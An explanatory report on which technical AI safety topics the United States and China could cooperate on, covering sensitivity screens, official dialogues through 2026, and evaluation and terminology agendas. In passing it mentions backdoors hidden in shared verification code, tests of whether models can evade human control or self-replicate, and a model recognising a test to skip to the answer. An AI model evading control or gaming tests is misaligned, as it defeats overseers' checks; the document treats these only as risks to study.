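# Choosing low-sensitivity topics for US–China technical AI safety cooperation

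## Why the choice of topic matters, and who is talking

Technical AI safety cooperation between the United States and China is work by researchers, companies or officials from both countries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer. The two countries are the leading powers in AI and compete hard over it, so anyone who wants them to cooperate must first decide on which topics. Topics differ in sensitivity, meaning how far work on them could advance a rival's AI capabilities, reveal security or commercial secrets, or create an opening for sabotage.

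*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, the parties agree on a goal and pursue it separately, as 27 nations and the European Union did when their ministers signed a statement on AI in Seoul. In collaboration, they do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. Collaboration exposes more to the other party than coordination does.

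### Shared risks and rival interests

The argument for cooperating at all is that harm from AI crosses borders. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, appeared the day before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. It noted that two leading American models of the time, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found software weaknesses that human experts had missed for decades. Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same, and a criminal could use either country's models against targets anywhere.

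*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adds two reasons an American official might care about what happens inside China. The first is that a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would hurt the world economy, roughly as the COVID pandemic did. The second is that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models in a risk evaluation.

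Another danger exists only because the two countries are rivals. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, newsletter article, May 2026).

But cooperation also raises the fear of helping a competitor. In the United States, this is mostly a fear of losing a lead. The US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China to keep its advantage in AI, and Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chinese writers describe the worry somewhat differently. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose views the same newsletter summarises, wants exchanges on safety but says China would not accept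 a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined. A topic can therefore be awkward for the United States because it gives too much away, or for China because it looks like submitting to inspection.

The American fear has a technical basis, because some safety techniques also make a system more capable. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, people compare a language model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will like. Developers then adjust the first model until it gives answers that the second model rates highly.

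Suppose the people doing the comparing prefer an answer that declines to explain how to build a bomb. The model learns to decline. But the same people also prefer answers that are clear and accurate and that do what the question asked, and the model learns this too, from the same comparisons. What comes out is safer and is also a better product. A country that taught its rival RLHF so that the rival's chatbots would be harder to misuse would have improved those chatbots for nearly every other purpose as well. (RLHF has been public for years, so nobody is guarding it now. The worry is about the next technique that works this way.)

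How much an externality matters depends on who gains from it. If a joint project makes everyone's systems more capable, some governments will object that the world has become more dangerous, or that they wanted the gain for themselves. A project may also create a differential advantage, meaning it helps one rival more than the other, and this most worries whichever country thinks it is ahead. Bucknall and colleagues would have governments check for both of these risks, and two others, before agreeing to a topic.

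Rivals can cooperate on a well-chosen topic without first easing their wider rivalry. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Both governments could see the benefit of avoiding an accidental war. Just as important, the early devices were simple enough that American experts could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

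It is much less certain whether AI safety offers many topics as separable as warhead locks. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but RLHF changes the system it is meant to make safe.

### Researchers already work together

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries do, including in AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and has remained the largest since.

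Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete, so "since" means up to 2022. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain. A large majority of the AI safety research done by Americans has no foreign co-author, so China is the biggest partner within a fairly small international share. A paper on a harmless topic also counts the same as one that a security official would have wanted to stop. The counts do show that joint work on AI safety was ordinary academic practice before the two governments held their first official dialogue on AI.

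The evidence for the later period is weaker. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay honoured in a contest, argues that research cooperation between the two countries intensified under the second Trump administration even as policy cooperation broke down. The essay uses "research cooperation" to mean the joint production of technical knowledge, shared vocabulary and risk assessments, which is broader than co-authorship. Its argument is based largely on the institutions that kept meeting.

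Companies have a longer history of US–China cooperation, and it can support arguments both for and against cooperating. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China, Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and benefited AI developers everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues also note that similar American joint ventures gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost.

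### Track I, Track II and the advisers

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, and Track II talks are unofficial ones between scholars, scientists and former officials. Track II participants can try out ideas that a serving official could not raise without seeming to concede something. They cannot commit their governments to anything, so their proposals bind no one until governments agree to them in Track I talks.

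The longest-running example on AI dates from 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began bringing experts together to discuss AI in national security. One of the people involved, R. David Edelman, had spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on the subject when he discussed it in *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast episode from July 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings with helping to prepare the first official talks, in 2024. That is plausible, but they do not trace how any particular idea passed from the meetings to the official talks, and both advocate dialogue.

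Brookings and CISS are two of the main sources of advice on what the governments should discuss. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, makes its case to foreign readers. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank like Brookings, has several researchers who follow Chinese AI policy closely. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, works to connect Chinese and foreign safety specialists. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, which carried Xiao's and Cai's views, and a report on the state of the field in China. It also runs a platform that independently evaluates the risks of leading models. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West draw up consensus statements.

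The circle of people recommending topics is small, and its members have often taken part in the same discussions, so when several of their organisations recommend the same topic, the recommendations should not be counted as independent. The Bucknall paper has 22 authors, including Scott Singer of Carnegie and two people, one of them Siddiqui, who work for the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS. None of the 22 lists a Chinese institution, so the paper describes what researchers at Western institutions think rivals could safely do together.

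### The official record

Track I talks on AI are recent. The US and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced an intergovernmental dialogue on it. AI Safety in China reported at the time that the dialogue could include the risks of advanced systems and ways to improve AI safety.

The dialogue met in Geneva in May 2024, and accounts of it differ. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as a meeting about military uses of AI. A subheading in Carnegie's commentary calls the earlier dialogues failures. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with producing the November 2024 agreement, in which Biden and Xi declared that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

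Even that agreement is easy to overstate. The safer reading is that a human must make the decision to launch, while AI may still have a part in the systems around that human. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two presidents also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. AI Safety in China, however, mentions only human control of the weapons and quotes no one who believes the broader promise exists. Sun Chenghao, another CISS scholar, calls a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

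The governments had planned further rounds of talks after Geneva but held none for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable, given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents with advanced systems were coming to light.

The thaw came during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups. He ranked the talks among the visit's three most important achievements and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks.

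They took about eighteen. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Trade negotiations are an odd setting for talks on AI safety, since the officials who opened those talks also bargain over tariffs.

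During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments formalized the conversation by establishing a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to set up a direct line for warnings about AI incidents. Each published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts match almost word for word, except that the American one has "Super Intelligence", now the US government's name for all artificial intelligence, where the Chinese one has "AI". China kept "AI" even though the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

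The texts also differ slightly on when the next exchange will happen, with the White House promising it "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). A month later Bessent said that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could mean the dialogue would hold a session, or only that the presidents would urge it forward.

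Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. But Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which carries the Chinese state news agency's account, mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of what Bessent said on his return. These accounts do not show whether officials met without announcing it, the presidents' own conversation replaced the promised exchange, or the session was postponed.

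## Screening a proposed topic for sensitivity

Universities and companies already follow rules when they work with partners in a rival country. An academic planning a joint project usually checks the partner's institution against sanctions lists, looks for military links and consults the US Commerce Department's list of export-controlled items. Companies must report some foreign investments to a government committee. But Bucknall and colleagues point out in an April 2025 paper that few of these checks deal with the details of a particular technology. The checks therefore give little help to someone deciding between, for example, research on watermarks and research on cyberattack tests. The paper offers four questions to help with such decisions.

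### Four questions about a topic

The first two questions are whether the work would advance AI capabilities everywhere and whether it would help the rival more than one's own country. The third is whether it would expose sensitive information about strategic technology outside AI. For example, two countries that wanted to estimate how much damage AI could do to their digital infrastructure might have to tell each other how that infrastructure works. The last is whether cooperation would give someone a chance to commit sabotage, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

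Bucknall and colleagues apply these questions to four areas of research. Verification is the use of technical methods to check claims about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures and best practices for developing, testing and deploying AI. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that safety researchers work with. Evaluation measures what AI systems can do and how they behave.

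| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

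These ratings are judgements based on argument, and no area is rated worse than "moderate" on any question. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, but that this is no reason to avoid the harder two. They did not weigh the benefits of working on each area, so a good rating means only that a topic is fairly safe.

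Protocols do best in this screening because writing them mostly means agreeing on what is already widely known. Both countries also have existing work to contribute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks, which describe how a company will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. In China, a think tank under the industry ministry had organised voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round.

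The "minimal" rating may slightly understate the risk of harm, though. States and companies have often used standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Chinese actors pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, then used the agreement to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues call such misuse an exception, and it falls well short of sabotage, but negotiators writing a shared AI standard should expect some of it.

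Verification is nearly as low in sensitivity. It checks a claim that someone has already made, so it need not reveal anything new about a system or improve its performance. The parties can also agree beforehand on what they will check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that a system meets a specification, needs more care because it could uncover properties of the system that its developers did not know about.

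Shared infrastructure is sensitive partly because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety experiments can also train more capable models, and connecting it to existing national systems may reveal how those systems work. However, a country that misused a shared cluster would be easier to catch than one doing the same work at home. Some infrastructure is hardly sensitive. The British AI safety institute and a Singaporean foundation have each released general software for running AI tests, and Bucknall and colleagues think such tools probably expose nothing about national infrastructure. A project can therefore be much safer than the rating for its area suggests.

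Evaluation does worse than verification mainly because tests for dangerous abilities use knowledge and techniques that a rival could turn to its own purposes.

### Checking the size of a training run

Suppose American and Chinese researchers want to jointly develop a method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model. Governments would need something like it to enforce an agreement limiting large training runs.

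The total number of calculations in a run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the calculations each chip can do per second, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 calculations a second will do about 3.5 × 10^25 calculations if they run for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

*Would the method advance AI everywhere?* It probably would not. Bucknall and colleagues use this case to show that verification need not advance capabilities, since confirming a total does not help anyone train a better model.

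*Would it help the rival more?* It need not, if the company has already declared the total and the method only confirms it. The figures behind the total are more sensitive. The 40 per cent in the example shows how efficiently the company's engineers use their chips, which a competitor would like to know. A good method would confirm the total without revealing those figures.

*Would it expose other sensitive information?* Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips could also learn what hardware it contains, where that hardware is vulnerable and what security systems protect the site. Engineers could instead build the check into the chips, but designing it might require deep knowledge of how the chips work. Some researchers have proposed mechanisms that would avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on the chip's specification.

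*Would it give an opening for sabotage?* A country that helped write the method could hide a backdoor in it and later use the backdoor to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in the open, by publishing the code and offering large rewards to outsiders who find flaws. This should work better for software than for chips, because anyone can read published code, but it is much harder to check whether a factory has built exactly the published design.

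So the topic passes, with conditions. Most of the sensitive information is involved only when someone applies the method to a real data centre. Researchers could develop and test the method on their own small training runs and leave the question of inspections to the governments.

### Screening for leaks

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, examines what people can discuss in unofficial talks without leaking sensitive information. It considers two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, in which a participant passes on knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. This is close to the question of whether the work helps the rival more. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a participant reveals how capable their country's systems are when their government would rather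 not disclose it.

None of the four questions exactly covers this kind of disclosure, which can happen even on a harmless topic. If a participant mentions that a company has started testing its models for a dangerous ability, the others may guess that its newest model has that ability. A participant who keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons may give the same impression, rightly or wrongly. The training-run method has this weakness too, because others may infer from a very large total that the model is very capable.

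It is less clear that such disclosure always does harm. Governments sometimes reveal their strength to reassure a rival or make an arms control agreement possible. In one formal model of a technology race, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, but in a later model this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of getting the technology first. Guest and Williams think ordinary national security concerns are a firmer reason for caution than the effect on racing.

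Most of the topics Guest and Williams recommend are about governance. Participants could compare what their countries have learned from regulating AI, or discuss how to assess a model's risks before its release. But the list also includes some technical research that does little to advance AI capabilities. Multi-agent safety, for example, deals with the harm that AI systems can cause when they interact, as fairly simple algorithms did in the "flash crash" that hit financial markets in 2010. Another topic is anomaly detection, which identifies when a system is behaving unusually. Participants usually keep such discussions safe by sticking to public information, though Guest and Williams accept that people would learn more if they could describe what they had seen in unreleased models.

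How much detail the participants go into can matter more than the topic. Bucknall and colleagues include the security of model weights among possible protocols. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.) Guest and Williams say that detailed information about how developers secure weights might be too risky to share. The two positions are compatible, because Bucknall and colleagues want rivals to share only high-level standards and to keep their own defences confidential.

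*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, offers a more cautious screen. It suggests that the "safer bet" may be to avoid technical cooperation altogether and instead discuss subjects such as risk management protocols or incident reporting.

RAND objects that technical exchange leaks capability in several ways. RLHF is directly useful for both safety and capability. Other techniques need some adapting. For example, a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train a model to carry them out. Sometimes safety research improves capability later and unexpectedly. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of computing power, including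 Chinese companies under American export controls.

RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress speeds up, even if China's many excellent AI researchers will probably discover most of these things anyway.

Later estimates of the gap give that answer some support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda drawn up by scientists from many countries, estimates that openly released models are 3 to 12 months behind the best ones. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese. If the gap is that small, an insight worth three months would close at least a quarter of it.

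Even so, RAND's rule seems too blunt. Officials can apply it easily because they can tell technical topics from non-technical ones without much expert help. But it would exclude the training-run method, which passes the four questions fairly well, and allow a conversation about which AI risks worry each side most, which could reveal a lot. RAND concedes that non-technical cooperation can encourage a country to use AI more boldly.

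### How much the warhead locks prove

RAND's introductory precedent, the Permissive Action Links that locked nuclear weapons during the Cold War, is also technical. But the United States shared only a modest amount with the Soviet Union. RAND writes that it "shared technology", while Bucknall and colleagues mention only basic designs. Neither account describes Americans supplying the locks themselves or working on Soviet weapons. For AI, the precedent supports telling a rival how a safeguard works and letting the rival build its own. It offers much less support for joint laboratories or shared computing clusters.

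The early devices could be shared partly because they were simple, but RAND also considers earlier contact between American and Soviet experts an important reason for the success. The United States did not have the same success with China or Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing, and RAND attributes this partly to the lack of earlier contact. American policymakers also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness for launch, increasing the overall danger.

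RAND compares AI safeguards to seatbelts and brakes, which can lead people to drive faster. A military that trusts its AI more may use it in more places, including some where it is still unreliable. The effect depends on what the recipient does with the safeguard, so a topic needs a separate sensitivity rating for each partner.

### Whether both sides want the topic

The second step is to check that both governments are interested in the topic, because a topic that only one of them cares about will not lead to cooperation, even if it passes every test for leaks.

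*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in existing documents from both countries. The same eight people published a peer-reviewed version in May 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Both versions use the same documents, so they count as one study. It is not fully independent of the screens above, since Siddiqui is also co-lead author of the Bucknall paper, and Guest and Williams thank him for his input.

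Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Some were government policies and others were companies' own rules for AI. The team compared the risks mentioned in the documents and the approaches to governing AI favoured in them, and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Documents from both countries list as concerns whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how algorithms reach their results. Involving many groups in governance is also favoured in both sets.

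The January version set aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing tensions, then matched the rest to a type of meeting. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that:

- the two governments discuss national security issues in Track I talks, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep such capabilities from non-state actors;
- governments and companies explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail), perhaps through the International Organization for Standardization;
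- industry groups bring in Chinese companies, particularly on content provenance, which means recording where a picture, video or text came from;
- Track II talks take up newer approaches to safety on which the two sides may already agree.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are sensitive but were not ruled out, probably because of the setting. In official (Track I) talks, governments can decide for themselves what to reveal, whereas a professor at an unofficial (Track II) meeting might reveal something without permission. Guest and Williams worry only about unintended disclosure, so some topics that are too risky for Track II could be acceptable in Track I.

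The study's evidence is out of date. Its American side relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, the day the study's first version came out. Documents also record only what governments and companies are willing to say in public, and the same word can mean different things in each country. For example, both countries want to prevent misuse of AI, but Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and as Guest and Williams observe, few Americans would consider it misuse to get a chatbot to depart from those values.

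Misuse by criminals and terrorists is the clearest shared concern in more recent statements. An article on the website of CISS, the Tsinghua centre, divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks, and identifies misuse as the best opportunity for early cooperation. Bessent gave much the same aim for the official talks in May 2026.

The wording of a proposal still needs care. In 2024 Guest and Williams were unsure whether China would support non-proliferation, meaning preventing more actors from getting powerful AI. The Chinese government was worried about criminals and terrorists, but it also held that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and it objected to American chip controls. It would probably be more open to a proposal to stop criminal misuse than to one to stop proliferation, even if the measures were similar.

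AI-enabled cyberattacks are the topic with the most obvious shared interest but also one of the more sensitive, because a detailed discussion soon gets to what each side's models can do and how each side defends its networks. When a topic meets only one of the two criteria, shared interest and low sensitivity, the governments have to find a part of it that meets both.

Researchers seem readier to agree than governments. The Singapore agenda has over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Bengio and colleagues cite the Bucknall paper in support of their view that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They go further in saying that agreeing on priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, has "little to no competitive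 cost". That is too sweeping if it covers everything on their agenda, which includes harder tests of cyberattack abilities and studies of how much AI helps would-be makers of biological weapons. Agreeing that such work is important costs little, but doing it together would cost more. (Bengio and Bucknall also each contributed to both documents, so this is not a second opinion.)

### How screening goes wrong

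A topic can become sensitive after people have started work on it. Bucknall and colleagues give the examples of nuclear research before governments treated it as a security matter, and AI in the early 2000s. Precautions that seemed sufficient then would not be now. When Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in 1998, few people would have considered neural networks a strategic technology.

A topic can now become sensitive within a year or two. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI abilities have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. A joint project on finding bugs automatically might have looked like routine software engineering in 2024, but in 2026 it would alarm security officials in both capitals. The IAPS list dates from May 2024 and the four-area ratings from April 2025, so anyone who uses them should ask the screening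 questions again. For a long project, the two sides need to agree on dates for repeating the screening and on a way for either side to stop.

Screening a topic also does not vet the people who take part. Attending a meeting can make participants easier targets for espionage whatever the topic, and Guest and Williams leave that risk out of their analysis. The older checks on partners and institutions are still necessary.

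Officials can also screen out too much. Guest and Williams concede that many insights about technical safety probably contribute at least a little to proliferation, so a ban on any contribution would exclude most of the field. One Chinese expert, quoted by AI Safety in China in May 2026, warned against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security matters. China has an interest in this argument, since American restrictions are an obvious target. But the warning applies to both governments, and ordinary academic work would be among the first things to suffer if either ignored it.

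## Setting an agenda on evaluation, terminology and incidents

Most advisers who want the two governments to discuss AI safety suggest some mix of three topics: how to evaluate AI systems, what the main terms mean and how to warn each other about incidents. Xiao's May 2026 essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, covers all three. It proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks on terminology and risk frameworks, and a way of communicating about AI incidents, especially when nobody is sure who caused them. It also suggests exercises in which the two sides rehearse a system failure that one of them might misread. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised Xiao's proposals, but its publisher, Concordia AI, commented only that the agenda and the format of participation would partly determine whether the talks achieved anything.

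### How far the advisers would go

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie commentary, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer because this serves its own security, whatever the other does. Talks help the two countries share good methods of detecting dangerous abilities and warnings about new threats. They also show each side how well the other understands a risk. Sheehan does not expect the Americans to believe a Chinese official who says China takes a risk "very seriously", but he thinks a long conversation often makes clear whether the other side has put serious work into the problem.

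Sheehan would leave the less sensitive topics to Track II and allow harder subjects in the official talks. He thinks one of the most valuable things to share would be approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. His rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even an adversary should probably have it. This rule would allow more sharing than RAND's preference for non-technical topics, but it is hard to apply. There is no scale for measuring whether a model is 25 per cent safer, and a small average gain in capability could hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. If a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would have the participants discuss their general approach to testing instead.

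MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree with Sheehan that the talks should not be a negotiation. Officials would exchange information about risks and how to reduce them, without trading concessions. Red lines might come later, once there was some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep three disputes out of the talks: American export controls, China's policy of releasing its models openly, and Chinese access to the best American models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, would go further and seek agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

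MacCarthy and Schonander call for modest expectations and want to keep the form of the talks modest, but some of their topics are more ambitious. Their short list of risks includes cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, alongside less sensitive problems such as defective code and mistaken recommendations.

The form matters because the 2024 Geneva meeting went badly. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called it "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

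Chinese advisers support many of the same topics but set conditions. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, says China can support compatible evaluation formats, shared risk terminology and exchanges on testing methods, but cannot accept one country's test results as an international standard or evaluations that become a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering details. American companies would be unlikely to want Chinese auditors examining theirs either, so an exchange about methods should easily meet the condition on audits.

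In her September article, Xiao suggests that the least politically sensitive topics may be protecting children and managing AI's effects on jobs and education. She may be right, but these are mostly questions of social policy, and talks limited to them would do little for technical safety. She also criticises her own government for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

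The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety ask for more than low-sensitivity work. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. At a later meeting in Venice, they highlighted research on verification, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Agreeing that a model should never help to design such weapons is easier than finding out whether a particular model could, because that requires the kind of test that rivals are least willing to share.

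### Which parts of evaluation to share

Bucknall and colleagues' reasons for caution about evaluation apply much more to some parts of it than to others. The most sensitive part is elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Testers need them because a model that seems harmless when asked casually may be dangerous when used by someone who tries harder. But the same techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

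Tests for dangerous abilities are also sensitive, partly because anyone who wants to build a dangerous model can use the scores to measure progress. Joint testing is riskier still, because each side may need access to the other's models and test systems and could compromise them. *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, recommends cooperation on "red-team testing", another name for adversarial testing. The proposal is reasonable if the two sides compare methods, but much more sensitive if they jointly attack each other's unreleased models.

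Other parts of evaluation are much easier to share, such as methods for detecting contaminated test data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers from a published test. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the model has already seen 30 of them with their answers, and it can solve half of the rest. It will score 65, although it would have scored about 50 on new questions. Testers in both countries have this problem, and a method for detecting it makes scores more accurate without improving the model.

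Reporting formats can also differ. If a model succeeds at a task once in 50 attempts, one tester may report a success rate of 2 per cent and another may report that the model can do the task. Both are correct, but a reader comparing the reports would be misled. A shared format could require testers to state the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on.

Bucknall and colleagues also recommend work on the theory of evaluation. They see a particular benefit in cooperating on multilingual tests, which require people who know the languages and cultures well. They suggest that tests for false or biased content would not expose sensitive information. That is true of military and commercial secrets, but American and Chinese officials would disagree about which statements on Taiwan were false.

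A hypothetical exchange about cyber evaluations shows where the division falls. An American team and a Chinese team each have a test in which a model tries to break into a copy of a company's network. A complete break-in takes 20 steps, and the model's score is the number it completes. The teams meet to compare methods.

| Part of the test | What the teams could discuss | What they should keep back |
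|---|---|---|
| Scoring | What counts as completing a step, and how to report failed attempts | The scores of unreleased models |
| Test data | How to check whether a model saw the tasks in training | The tasks themselves |
| Elicitation | Roughly how much effort went into getting the best performance | The prompts, tools and extra training that raised the score |
| Attack methods | The broad types of attack that the test covers | Working attack code and unrepaired software flaws |
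| Containment | How to keep the model from reaching the real internet | Weaknesses in their own test systems |

Elicitation is the hardest row to settle. Suppose the American team's model completed 6 steps at first and 13 after a month of work on prompts and tools. If the team explains that the score of 13 took a month of work, the Chinese team can interpret it properly. But if the Americans give both figures, they also reveal that they can more than double the model's performance, and the Chinese team will want to know how. The two teams could agree to describe effort only in broad bands, such as "less than a day" or "more than a week". Singer (2026), in the Carnegie commentary published just before the Beijing summit, makes a similar proposal and would leave out prompting methods and specialist knowledge that has both civilian and harmful uses.

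Both teams could still learn a good deal. If the Chinese team found that its model had recognised the simulated network from a published exercise and skipped straight to the answer, the American team could check its own test for the same fault.

The US government now seems to want some version of this exchange. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for testing models before release. Xiao had asked for something similar in September, listing expectations about testing before release among the subjects on which the two sides could converge.

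Bessent's phrase "best practices" could refer to less sensitive or more sensitive topics. An exchange about who tests a model, at what stage and what happens when it fails would be mostly about protocols and fairly safe. But if the phrase means how to find out what a model can do in a cyberattack, officials will need to agree on limits before the experts start talking.

### Agreeing on what words mean

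The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so even the name of the subject is difficult to translate. English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which means preventing accidents and harmful behaviour by the system, from AI security, which means protecting the system from deliberate attack. A Chinese official who proposes a project on AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that deceives its users or of thieves who steal its weights. The translator has to choose a word, and an American who would welcome "safety testing" might be alarmed by "security testing".

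Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue found early on that the lack of shared definitions was "a limiting factor" in understanding each other's views, according to Brookings (2025). Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) records that in September 2023 they were discussing 25 overlapping terms and planned to publish a joint glossary.

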